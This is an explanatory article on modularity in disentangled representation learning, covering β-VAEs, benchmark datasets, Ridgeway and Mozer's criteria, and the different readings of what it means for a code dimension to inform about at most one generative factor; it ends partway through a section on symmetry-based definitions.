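# Modularity in disentangled representations: when each learned code dimension informs about at most one factor

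## What are codes, generative factors and disentangled representations?

In machine learning, an encoder, usually a neural network, turns an input such as an image into a learned representation called a code, which is a short list of numbers. The code is modular if each number carries information about at most one of the factors that determined the input. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) stated this requirement in almost the same words in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*.

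Modularity is part of the wider idea of a disentangled representation, a code that keeps apart the things that vary separately in the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* that disentanglement has no agreed definition. Most authors include modularity in it, and some add that each factor should occupy few code dimensions or be easy to read from the code.

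The word "modularity" has other meanings in related fields. In network science, it measures how strongly a graph divides into communities, which are groups of nodes with more links among themselves than expected by chance. Engineers also call a neural network modular when they build or train its parts separately and then join them, but such a network can still produce codes in which every dimension mixes several factors.

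### A running example

Suppose a program draws one white shape on a black square of 64 × 64 pixels. Before each drawing, it independently and randomly picks a shape (square, ellipse or heart), one of six sizes, one of 32 horizontal positions and one of 32 vertical positions. These four choices are the generative factors. They fully determine the image, so there are 3 × 6 × 32 × 32 = 18,432 possible images. This is a simplified version of dSprites, a test dataset from Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) that also rotates each shape. Researchers often assume that real data arise in the same two steps, first a draw of factor values and then an observation that depends on them, although the second step may add randomness of its own.

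An image in this set is a list of 4,096 pixel values, and no pixel depends on just one factor. Whether the middle pixel is white depends on where the shape is, how big it is and, if the pixel is near the shape's edge, which shape it is. The encoder receives only the pixels. Suppose it outputs four numbers for each image. Those numbers are the image's code, and each position in the list is a code dimension, which in a trained network is one neuron. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) write v for the factor values, x for the image and z for the code. A generative process turns v into x, and the encoder turns x into z.

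One encoder might put horizontal position in dimension 1, vertical position in dimension 2, size in dimension 3 and shape in dimension 4, which makes its code modular. Another might encode size and shape the same way but put the sum of the two positions in dimension 1 and their difference in dimension 2. The two codes contain the same information and differ only in how they arrange it across the dimensions. For example, adding the second code's first two dimensions and halving the result gives the horizontal position. But moving the object sideways changes both of those dimensions, and neither alone is enough to determine the object's horizontal or vertical position. Researchers call such a code entangled.

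People hoped that modular codes would be readable because a person could name each dimension once, "size" for instance, and then read its value for any image without untangling the rest. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, also expected that a very simple classifier could identify one factor from such a code whatever the values of the others, and they counted this as interpretability.

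### Entropy and mutual information

"Carries information about" has an exact meaning here. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks. For a variable X that takes value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. In the running example, horizontal position has 32 equally likely values and so an entropy of log₂ 32 = 5 bits, while shape, with three values, has about 1.58.

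Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

For example, let shape be 0 for a square and 1 for an ellipse, let size be 0 for small and 1 for large, and let all four combinations be equally likely. A code dimension that copies the shape bit removes all uncertainty about shape and none about size, so its mutual information is 1 bit with shape and 0 with size. It meets the modularity requirement because it is informative about only one factor.

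A dimension could also hold the sum of the two bits. The sum is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time, and in those cases both bits are known. The other half of the time the sum is 1, and the image is equally likely to be a small ellipse or a large square, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about shape. The average remaining uncertainty is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ bit, so the dimension has 1 − ½ = ½ bit of mutual information with shape. By symmetry it has ½ bit with size, so it informs about two factors and fails the requirement.

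Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract, so a code can be informative in this sense and still be awkward to use. Ridgeway and Mozer draw two codes that each hold 1 bit about a two-valued factor. A single straight line separates the two values in one code but not in the other.

### The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

Most of the encoders in this literature are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE trains two networks together: the encoder, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. For each code dimension the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. Training then draws the actual value as μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from this noisy draw. The quantity that training maximises has two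 terms:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first rewards good reconstruction by being high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the encoder when its distribution for an image, q(z | x), departs from a fixed reference distribution p(z), usually a standard normal with independent dimensions. For one code dimension the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a dimension with these values for every image outputs only noise. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each dimension as a noisy channel and the penalty as an upper limit on the information the channels can transmit. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as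 the code.

The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues multiplies the penalty by a number β. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and the interesting cases have β above 1. Locatello and colleagues show that the penalty, averaged over the data, splits into the mutual information between images and codes plus the distance between p(z) and the distribution of codes across the whole data set. A larger β therefore reduces the information in the code and pushes the code dimensions towards statistical independence, because p(z) has independent dimensions.

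Code dimensions can be independent of each other without being modular. If the two positions in the running example followed bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference would be independent of each other, but each would depend on both positions. Higgins and colleagues make the same point about older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, whose components need not line up with the generative factors.

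In practice, a higher β often gives cleaner codes. Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and one with β = 150 on images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four code dimensions, while the other network used two. Higgins and colleagues trained a network with ten code dimensions and β = 4 on images of 2D shapes. One dimension encoded horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, and two encoded rotation, apparently as its sine and cosine. None of the dimensions they list encoded shape alone. In the ordinary VAE they trained for comparison, all but one of the dimensions mixed at least two factors.

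Raising β in a β-VAE loses detail. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that the training objective cannot rise as β increases, and links this to worse reconstructions and more independent code dimensions. Ridgeway and Mozer measured a related trade-off on images of video-game characters, where raising β improved modularity but made the factor values harder to recover from the code.

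Which details are lost first depends on how many pixels they affect. Burgess and colleagues fed the true factor values of dSprites images through a bottleneck whose capacity they increased during training. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the reconstructions got only the position right. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that some trained β-VAEs with β = 4 did not encode the rotation of a cube, and their decoders drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place instead.

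Higgins and colleagues found that too high a β can also harm disentanglement itself. On their measure, codes were least entangled at a middle value of β. Their explanation is that a code with too little capacity for all the factors has to compress them into blends. This doesn't quite fit the cube, where the code seems to have dropped a whole factor, and a code that leaves out a factor can still be modular. The bottleneck experiment can't show whether low capacity causes blending, because Burgess and colleagues gave that network factors that were already separated, so it had no opportunity to blend them. It seems clear that the right β varies with the data set and the network, and that someone has to search for it.

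### Why tests use data with known factors

That search requires a way to tell good codes from bad ones. Reconstruction quality is not a suitable measure, because Higgins and colleagues often got the sharpest reconstructions from entangled codes. At first, researchers judged codes by eye. They changed one code dimension at a time, decoded the result and looked at what had changed in the image. To score a code numerically, researchers have to compare each dimension with the true value of each factor, so they need a record of those values. Carbonneau and colleagues found very few scores that can be computed without them. Some scores also require new images in which one factor stays fixed while the rest vary, which is why Locatello and colleagues assumed access to the entire generative process when they evaluated their models. Researchers have that access when a program draws the images, but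 not when all they have is a collection of photographs.

Another difficulty with photographs is that real-world factors seldom vary independently. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, where colour depends on the type of fruit. A code dimension that tracked colour perfectly would also carry information about type, so it would seem to lack modularity because the two factors are dependent in the data.

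Four image sets turn up again and again:

| Data set | Images | Factors, with number of values |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 drawings of a white shape on black | shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| small NORB | Photographs of 50 toys | category (5), toy within the category (10), camera elevation (9), direction of view (18), lighting (6) |
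| Cars3D | Colour renderings of 3D car models | mainly the car model and the angle of view |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000 colour renderings of one object in a room | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |

Matthey and colleagues describe dSprites as a "unit test" for disentanglement, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. They list colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white. Every combination of values occurs once, without noise, so the factors are exactly independent, and knowing the shape doesn't help predict the size. Burgess and Kim (2018) built their *3D Shapes Dataset* the same way. Huang and LeCun (2005) released *The small NORB Dataset, V1.0* for research on recognising objects from their shape. People working on disentanglement took it up later because its makers had recorded the toy, the lighting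 and the camera position for every picture.

These datasets are a narrow sample of the world. Locatello and colleagues used all four, along with variants of dSprites and a set of robot-arm images. They call their setting a toy scenario, with only images, most of them synthetic, and a few discrete factors that are independent and evenly distributed.

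## Where did the modularity requirement come from?

The idea that different parts of a representation should carry different information is much older than the β-VAE. It began in neuroscience as a requirement on how the elements of a code relate to each other, and the early versions did not compare the code with generative factors.

### Factorial codes

Horace Barlow, a neurophysiologist, studied what an animal gains by recoding the signals from its senses. In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) considered an animal learning which events predict a reward, which requires knowing how often each event happens anyway. Many events are combinations, such as a fruit being both red and round, and there are too many combinations to keep a count of each. If the elements of the code are statistically independent, the animal doesn't need those counts. For example, if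 10% of fruits are red, 20% are round, and the two are independent, then 2% are both. Without independence, the figure could be anything from 0 to 10%. Barlow (1989) wrote in *Unsupervised Learning* that independence also lets an animal associate a reward with a logical combination of elements, not only with single ones.

A code with independent elements y₁ to yₙ is called factorial, because the probability of the whole code is a product:

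P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × … × P(yₙ).

The name refers to this multiplication, not to generative factors. Barlow and colleagues searched for such codes by minimising the sum of the elements' separate entropies among codes that lose no information. That sum is never smaller than the entropy of the whole code, and equals it only when the elements are independent. A lossless code has the same entropy as its input, so lowering the sum can only remove dependence between elements.

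Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, turned the search into a training method for neural networks. Each code element gets a second network, a predictor, which receives all the other elements and learns to guess the missing one. The method uses a single quantity for both jobs:

V = ½ Σᵢ Σₚ (Pᵢᵖ − yᵢᵖ)²,

where yᵢᵖ is the value of element i for input p and Pᵢᵖ is the guess. Training adjusts the predictors to lower V and the encoder to raise it. If this succeeds, the other elements give no help in guessing any one of them. The predictors can be non-linear, so they can pick up dependences that correlation misses, for example when a third element is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Schmidhuber tried the method only on toy problems and suspected that finding factorial codes in general might be NP-hard, which would make a fast method for every case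 unlikely.

One of Schmidhuber's examples comes close to modularity. If images show several objects that move independently, the position of each object should go to a different code element. But the formal criterion depends only on the code, so it differs from modularity. Independent dimensions can still mix factors. For example, the sum and difference of two positions can be independent, although each depends on both positions. Conversely, two code dimensions that both copy the size of an object are modular and completely dependent on each other.

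Barlow later gave up part of the original theory, which held that the brain recodes sensory signals partly to save neurons. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow pointed out that the two human optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons. Barlow concluded that the emphasis on compression and economy had been wrong, but still saw the same merit in independent elements. A similar disagreement arose in 2018 over whether a code that keeps factors separate should also be small.

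### From independent elements to factors of variation

In the early 2010s, deep-learning researchers began to describe their goal in terms of the factors that produced the data. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses face photographs as an example. Identity and expression both affect the pixels, and identity may have the larger effect even though it is irrelevant to recognising an expression. A representation that separated the two would be useful both for identifying people and for recognising expressions.

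Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made this a general aim for the field. Their example was a scene in which light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact, so that a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They distinguished disentangling from invariance, the older goal of making features insensitive to whatever doesn't matter for a task. Invariance discards information, and a designer often can't know in advance what later tasks will need. They therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible while losing as little information as practical.

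They also saw a resemblance to independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method that tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures. In its simplest form, ICA assumes that the data are a linear mixture, and they doubted that this could describe complex real-world data. They wrote that it was an open question how to turn disentangling into something a network could train on.

None of this specified how many factors a single code dimension may carry. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) more specifically described the ideal representation as one from which a linear transformation can recover a factor, preferably using only a few elements. These properties were later called explicitness and compactness. Any number of factors could still share an element.

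Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, brought the two lines of work together. The survey lists three desirable properties of a representation: it should be compact and faithful to the input, explicit, and interpretable. Ridgeway used "explicit" to mean that an attribute should be easy to recover and free of interference from other attributes. For a set of coloured shapes, for example, changing the shape shouldn't alter the impression of colour. Freedom from interference is close to modularity, but it did not yet have its own name.

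Ridgeway also argued that people can interpret a representation more easily if it is unique. A solution from principal component analysis is not unique, because rotating it gives another that is equally valid, so there is no good reason to name any particular axis. Ridgeway still counted compactness as an advantage in this survey, but two years later argued against making it part of the definition.

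### Two groups and three properties

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, complained that researchers still mostly judged codes by looking at pictures. They started from an ideal code, which, if it has as many dimensions as there are factors, should be the list of factor values, perhaps reordered and rescaled. A table of how much each dimension (row) informs about each factor (column) would then have exactly one non-zero entry in every row and column. Any surplus dimensions should be dead, meaning that they inform about none of the factors.

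A code departs from this ideal when one dimension captures several factors (several entries in a row) or when one factor uses several dimensions (several entries in a column). Eastwood and Williams called the absence of the first fault "disentanglement" and the absence of the second "completeness". They credit Yang and Amari (1997) with an earlier error measure for ICA that added up similar terms for rows and columns. Keeping the row and column terms separate shows which fault a code has. Their third property, "informativeness", is how accurately a trained predictor can recover the factor values from the code.

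Ridgeway and Mozer arrived at almost the same list of criteria as Eastwood and Williams in the same year. They state that they developed theirs independently, and they found the agreement encouraging.

| Property | Ridgeway and Mozer | Eastwood and Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Each code dimension informs about at most one factor | modularity | disentanglement |
| Each factor occupies one or a few code dimensions | compactness | completeness |
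| Factor values can be recovered from the whole code | explicitness | informativeness |

The terms matched in the table differ in some ways. Eastwood and Williams use "disentanglement" for one of three properties, while most other authors use it for the whole idea. Completeness requires a single dimension per factor, but compactness allows "one or a few". In the last row, explicitness requires a simple rule for recovering the values, whereas informativeness depends on the predictor, since a flexible predictor can recover information that a linear one can't. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) adopted Ridgeway and Mozer's terms but divided explicitness into how much information the code holds and how simple that information is to extract.

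Ridgeway and Mozer infer from their definition of modularity that the dimensions of a modular code can be partitioned into groups, one for each factor, and that the values in a group don't change when the other factors change. Each dimension goes in the group for the factor it informs about, and dimensions that inform about no factor can go in any group. In the running example, dimensions 1, 2 and 5 might all belong to the group for horizontal position. Resizing the shape would then leave all three unchanged.

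The claim about groups is slightly stronger than the definition, which applies to one dimension at a time, because two dimensions can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. Still, the partition makes modularity useful for editing or reading a code, because it shows which dimensions to check for each factor and which can safely be ignored.

### Codes with some of the properties

Ridgeway and Mozer drew sixteen small two-dimensional codes to show that the three properties are distinct. Eight are free of noise, and the other eight are noisy versions of them. These five are among the noise-free codes:

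| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, one on each axis | yes | yes | yes |
| Two factors, both spread over both axes | no | no | yes |
| Two factors sharing one axis | no | yes | for one factor |
| One four-valued factor spread over two axes | yes | no | yes |
| One four-valued factor along one axis | yes | yes | no |

The sum-and-difference code in the running example resembles the second row, since it is explicit but not modular.

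An example for the third row is a dimension that is 0 for a small square, 1 for a small ellipse, 2 for a large square and 3 for a large ellipse. Each factor uses only one dimension, so the code is compact. A threshold at 1.5 separates small from large. The dimension also determines the shape exactly, but no single threshold separates squares from ellipses because they alternate along the axis.

The code in the last row isn't explicit, even though a factor laid out neatly along one axis seems very readable. Ridgeway and Mozer call a code explicit if a straight line can separate each value from all the others. When four values sit in a row, no single line can isolate either of the middle ones, though one could isolate any of the four if they sat at the corners of a square. The result depends on the classifier, and Ridgeway and Mozer note that one that fits a bell curve to each value would have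 no trouble with the row. They chose straight lines because the layers of a neural network begin by computing weighted sums of their inputs.

In the noisy versions, the points for different factor values overlap. This removes explicitness but doesn't change the other two properties. A code can therefore be perfectly modular even if a factor can't be reliably recovered from it.

The examples illustrate compactness and explicitness better than modularity. Eight of the sixteen codes represent only one factor, so their dimensions can't mix factors and all eight count as modular. Of the eight codes with two factors, only the one in the first row and its noisy version are modular.

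### Should a code also be compact?

Ridgeway and Mozer argued that modularity and explicitness, but not compactness, should define a disentangled representation. Modularity isn't enough by itself because a code made entirely of dead dimensions would satisfy it. Explicitness isn't enough either, because an encoder that copies every factor into every part of the code makes all the factors easy to recover without separating them. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) describes this encoder and also concludes that modularity and explicitness are the two defining properties.

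Their first argument against compactness concerns angles, such as an object's orientation θ from 0° to 360°. A compact code would store θ in one dimension, but then 359° and 1° are 358 units apart, although the two images are nearly identical. Storing the pair (sin θ, cos θ) instead places orientations on a circle, where those two are about 0.03 apart and opposite orientations are 2 apart. The pair preserves the similarity between images but needs a second dimension. It is still modular because both dimensions inform only about orientation.

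Trained networks also use several code dimensions for one factor. The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues used two for rotation, and Eastwood and Williams found the same pattern in networks trained on images of a teapot that varied in viewing direction, elevation and three colour values. They trained a VAE, a β-VAE and InfoGAN, each with ten code dimensions. InfoGAN is an image generator trained so that its code can be recovered from its images. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, all three networks scored at least 0.90 for every colour value, but only 0.44, 0.28 and 0.59 respectively for viewing direction, which is circular. Two of the dimensions that InfoGAN used for viewing direction resembled a sine and a cosine.

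Eastwood and Williams agreed that a single ordinary variable can't represent a circle well, but they saw this as a limitation of models whose code dimensions are all unbounded straight lines. They kept completeness as a criterion, so their ideal code still has one number per factor, and they used the result as a reason to choose non-linear predictors.

Ridgeway and Mozer's second argument is that a network trained to find a minimal code has few acceptable solutions and may get stuck in a poor one. Spare dimensions create many more equivalent solutions. Seven factors can each be given their own dimension in 5,040 ways if there are seven dimensions, and in about 860 million ways if there are 22. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same network with and without spare dimensions. It is also a reason not to force compactness during training, but it doesn't show that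 a compact code would be worse once found.

The main argument for keeping compactness is that compact codes are easier to interpret, as Ridgeway and Mozer concede. Someone who reads sin θ = 0.5 from one dimension can't tell 30° from 150° without finding the dimension that encodes cos θ. This is a small inconvenience with two dimensions, but a code could spread one factor over fifty and still be modular and explicit. Compactness was also the usual assumption at the time. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that most recent methods and most scores expected one dimension per factor, though it also lists many approaches that allowed several, as its own definition does.

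The angle argument seems convincing against a strict rule of one dimension per factor. It is much weaker against Ridgeway and Mozer's wording, "one or a few", which a sine and cosine pair would appear to meet. However, they classify sample codes that spread a factor over two dimensions as not compact. Neither argument rules out a looser preference for few dimensions.

### The F-statistic experiment

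Ridgeway and Mozer also proposed a way to train modular codes. They started from deep embedding, in which a network learns to place inputs of the same class close together and inputs of different classes far apart. Most such methods measure distance across the whole code. Rotating the code doesn't change those distances, so training doesn't favor a code with one factor on each axis over a rotated one that mixes them.

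Their loss, the quantity that training minimises, looks at one dimension at a time. For two classes it computes the F statistic, which compares the spread between the classes with the spread inside them:

s = (n₁ + n₂ − 2) × (spread between classes) / (spread within classes),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples and both spreads are sums of squared differences from a mean. The F distribution then gives Φ, the probability that s would be smaller than this if the two classes really had the same mean. A value of Φ near 1 indicates a clear separation.

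Suppose one class has the values 1, 2 and 3 on some dimension and the other has 5, 6 and 7. The spread between the classes is 24 and the spread within them is 4, so s = 4 × 24/4 = 24 and Φ is about 0.99. If the second class had the values 2, 3 and 4 instead, s would be 1.5 and Φ about 0.71. The loss, −ln Φ, is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, so training would mainly increase the separation between classes in the second case.

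For each pair of classes, the method applies this loss only to the d dimensions that already separate them best. Two classes that differ in hair colour but share a weapon therefore don't have to differ on every dimension. In the disentangling experiments d was 2, so the method didn't push each factor into a single dimension.

Ridgeway and Mozer call the source of their training signal an unnamed-factor oracle. It picks a factor and sorts a set of images by whether they match on that factor, without naming it. They compare this to a children's game in which the child has to work out why one object is not like the others. They thought crowdsourced workers could easily supply such judgements, but in the experiments the labels came from the data sets.

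They used two sets of images:

- Sprites contains 60 × 60 pixel video-game characters. Seven factors (body, arms, hair, gender, armour, greaves and weapon) give 672 different characters, and the code had 22 dimensions.
- From small NORB they took the toy, with 50 values, and reduced camera elevation and direction of view to two values each. They treated lighting as noise, and the code had 20 dimensions.

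Ridgeway and Mozer compared the F-statistic loss with two established embedding losses. The triplet loss trains a network to place an image nearer to one from its own class than to one from another class. The histogram loss trains it to place all pairs from the same class closer together than any pair from different classes. On both image sets, the F-statistic loss gave the highest modularity, measured by a score they built from mutual information. It also gave the highest explicitness on small NORB. On Sprites, all three methods had near-maximum explicitness, and the F-statistic loss's small lead over the histogram loss was not statistically reliable. All three learned from labels for one factor at a time, so this is fairly good evidence that the loss itself improved modularity.

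The comparison with the β-VAE is harder to interpret because a β-VAE gets no labels, and Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair. On Sprites, they trained β-VAEs with β set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the F-statistic codes were better than all of them on both scores. This was still true when the training signal for the F-statistic codes indicated only whether two images showed the same character, without separating the factors.

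Comparing the β-VAEs with each other is more informative. A higher β improves modularity but reduces explicitness, the trade-off mentioned earlier that Ridgeway and Mozer said nobody had reported before. If they had measured only modularity, the highest β would have looked best, even though its code was the worst for recovering the factor values. The finding comes from one data set and four settings, but it supports their decision to require explicitness as well as modularity.

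## What does "information about at most one factor" mean when factors interact or are correlated?

The requirement that each code dimension inform about at most one factor has at least three readings. These are equivalent when the factors are independent and each dimension copies one of them, but they differ when a dimension responds to a combination of factors or when the factors are correlated in the data.

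### Three readings

- The pairwise reading takes the factors one at a time. A dimension passes if it has non-zero mutual information with at most one of them.
- The functional reading requires the dimension to be a function of one factor, so that anyone who knows that factor can work out the dimension's value. If the encoder adds noise, the probabilities of the values must depend on one factor only.
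- The interventional reading concerns changes. There must be one factor such that changing any of the others, while holding that one fixed, leaves the dimension unchanged.

Ridgeway and Mozer used the pairwise reading in their main text, where an ideal dimension has high mutual information with a single factor and none with the rest. In their appendix, they used the interventional reading, where the dimensions assigned to a factor are invariant to the other factors.

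Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, define modularity by the functional reading. They treat the generative process and the encoder as one function from factors to codes, and call the code modular if this is a "product function", meaning that it consists of separate functions working side by side, one for each factor. They give these two codes for a pair of bits, where a, b, c and d are any numbers:

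| Factors | Not a product function | Product function |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 2) | (a, c) |
| 0, 1 | (3, 4) | (a, d) |
| 1, 0 | (5, 6) | (b, c) |
| 1, 1 | (7, 8) | (b, d) |

In the middle column, the first code dimension takes four different values, so it depends on both bits. In the right-hand column, it is either a or b, depending only on the first bit.

*A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* proves that the functional and interventional readings are equivalent when every combination of factor values is possible. If a dimension is a function of an object's shape alone, changing the object's size can't affect it. Conversely, if changing the size never affects the dimension, we can fix the size at any value and record the dimension's value for each shape. This gives the dimension as a function of shape, and the function is the same whichever size we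 chose.

Unlike the functional reading, the pairwise reading depends on how often each combination of factor values occurs. If the factors are independent, a function of one factor carries no information about another, so any dimension that passes the functional reading also passes the pairwise one, though a dimension can pass the pairwise reading without passing the functional one.

### Factors that interact

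The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. In the earlier example, shape (1 for an ellipse) and size (1 for large) are independent, fair bits. A code dimension equal to their XOR is 1 for small ellipses and large squares, and 0 for large ellipses and small squares.

Half of the squares are small and half are large, so this dimension is 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half. The same is true for ellipses. Knowing the shape therefore doesn't help predict the dimension, and their mutual information is zero. By symmetry, the dimension also has zero mutual information with size. But shape and size together determine the dimension exactly, so it has 1 bit of mutual information with the pair.

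This dimension is modular under the pairwise reading, which even makes it look as if it carries no information about the factors. It isn't modular under the other two readings, because it isn't a function of either factor alone and changing either one always flips it.

An entire code can satisfy the pairwise reading in this way. If one dimension copies the shape and another holds the XOR, the code keeps all the information about both factors, but recovering the size requires both dimensions because neither is informative about it alone. Requiring explicitness in Ridgeway and Mozer's sense would expose the problem, because small and large objects sit on opposite diagonals and no straight line separates them. A test with a more flexible predictor would miss it, because that predictor could recover the size perfectly.

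Information theorists use "synergy" for information that appears only when variables are combined, and *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) describes XOR as its canonical example. In *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, Tokui and Sato (2021) split a learned code's information about one factor into four parts: information found only in a given dimension, information found only in the rest of the code, information found in both, and synergy between them. In the code above, all the information about size is synergy. They also found that different training methods produced different types of entanglement in VAEs, which suggests that checking variables one at a time can miss something in trained networks too.

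The same split applies to one dimension and several factors, which is the case that matters for modularity. The sum of two independent fair bits has ½ bit of mutual information with each bit but 1.5 bits with the pair, so at least half a bit is available only when the two are considered together. Even without this joint information, the sum isn't modular under the pairwise reading, because its mutual information with each bit is nonzero.

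The XOR's mutual information with each factor is exactly zero only because the bits are fair. If 60% of the objects were ellipses and, independently, 60% were large, the XOR would have about 0.03 bits of mutual information with each factor. It would fail the pairwise reading, but so narrowly that a test on real data might not detect it. The mix of images would have changed while the encoder stayed the same. The *Meta-analysis* calls this a loophole in definitions that use mutual information, because they treat the distribution of factors as fixed when it may differ between training and later use.

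### Factors that are correlated

Correlation causes the opposite error. Suppose that shape and size are still fair bits but now agree 90% of the time, so that most images show small squares or large ellipses. A code dimension copies the shape perfectly and ignores the size. Before anyone reads it, the uncertainty about size is 1 bit. Afterwards, there is a 90% chance that the size bit matches, and the remaining uncertainty is

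−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The dimension therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about size as well as 1 bit about shape. It isn't modular under the pairwise reading, even though it depends only on shape and resizing the object wouldn't change it.

A better encoder couldn't fix this, because when two bits are correlated, any dimension that responds to only one of them also informs about the other, unless it carries no information at all. An informative dimension can pass the pairwise reading only by using the second bit to cancel the correlation. For example, it could be 1 for every small ellipse and for a random one in nine of the large ellipses, and 0 otherwise. Ellipses make up 10% of the small objects and 90% of the large ones, so the dimension is 1 for 10% of each group and carries no information about size. It still carries about 0.11 bits about shape. Under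 the pairwise reading, this dimension is more modular than the perfect copy, even though it responds differently to small and large ellipses and loses most of the information about shape. This seems a strong reason not to use the pairwise reading on correlated data.

Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, propose a conditional definition instead. A code dimension z is modular with respect to a factor vᵢ if

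I(z; all other factors | vᵢ) = 0,

which means that once vᵢ is known, the dimension gives no further information about the others. In the example, someone who already knows the shape has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about size. Reading the copy of the shape leaves this at 0.47, so the conditional information is zero and the dimension passes. All of the 0.53 bits came through the shape.

The conditional definition also handles XOR correctly. Once the shape is known, the XOR determines the size, which is 1 bit of conditional information, so the dimension is not modular. The definition works in both cases because it is equivalent to the functional reading when the factors fully determine the code. The conditional information then equals H(z | vᵢ), the uncertainty about the dimension that remains once vᵢ is known, which is zero exactly when the dimension is a function of vᵢ. Almudévar and colleagues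 found that two common modularity scores fall when factors become dependent, even if the mapping from factors to code stays the same.

### Combinations that never occur

When applied to a fixed data set, the functional reading and the conditional definition can miss a dependence on a second factor, because they cover only the combinations of factor values in the data. Suppose the data contain yellow bananas, yellow lemons and red strawberries, but no red bananas. If a code dimension is 1 for yellow bananas and 0 for everything else, the type of fruit determines its value on every image, so it passes both. But painting a banana red would change the value to 0, so the dimension fails the interventional reading.

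Correlation alone doesn't create this gap. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes independence from a weaker assumption, factorised support. Independence means that knowing one factor doesn't help to predict another, while factorised support requires only that every combination of their values is possible. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background aren't independent, but a cow can stand on sand. If the data include some images of this kind, they can show whether a "cow" dimension also depends on the background.

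Roth and colleagues point out that with many factors, no data set of realistic size can contain every combination, so they require only that every pair of values of any two factors occur. This requirement is much easier to meet, but it doesn't always let us tell whether a dimension depends on one factor or several. If a third bit is always the XOR of two others, every pair of values occurs, yet a dimension that computes the XOR of the first two is indistinguishable from one that copies the third.

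The readings give these verdicts on the examples, with the functional reading applied to the combinations that occur:

| Code dimension | Factors in the data | Pairwise | Functional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies shape | shape and size independent | pass | pass | pass |
| Adds shape and size | independent | fail | fail | fail |
| XOR of shape and size | independent and fair | pass | fail | fail |
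| Copies shape | agree 90% of the time | fail | pass | pass |
| Detects yellow bananas | no red bananas | fail | pass | fail |

The interventional interpretation comes closest to what people want from a modular code, since anyone who reads or edits one dimension needs to know that the other factors don't affect it. It is also the hardest to check, because the test requires new inputs in which only one factor changes.

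### Definitions from symmetry

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* starts from the changes a scene can undergo. In its example, one object on a small grid can move horizontally or vertically and change colour. Colours lie on a circle, and an object that leaves one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side. The possible changes form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. This group splits into subgroups for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Each subgroup leaves the other two properties unchanged, and changes from different subgroups have the same result in any order.

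A code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation of the world has a matching transformation of the code.
2. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code. In symbols, f(g·w) = g·f(w), where w is the state of the world, g is a transformation and f turns states into codes.
3. The code splits into parts, and each part changes under only one of the subgroups.

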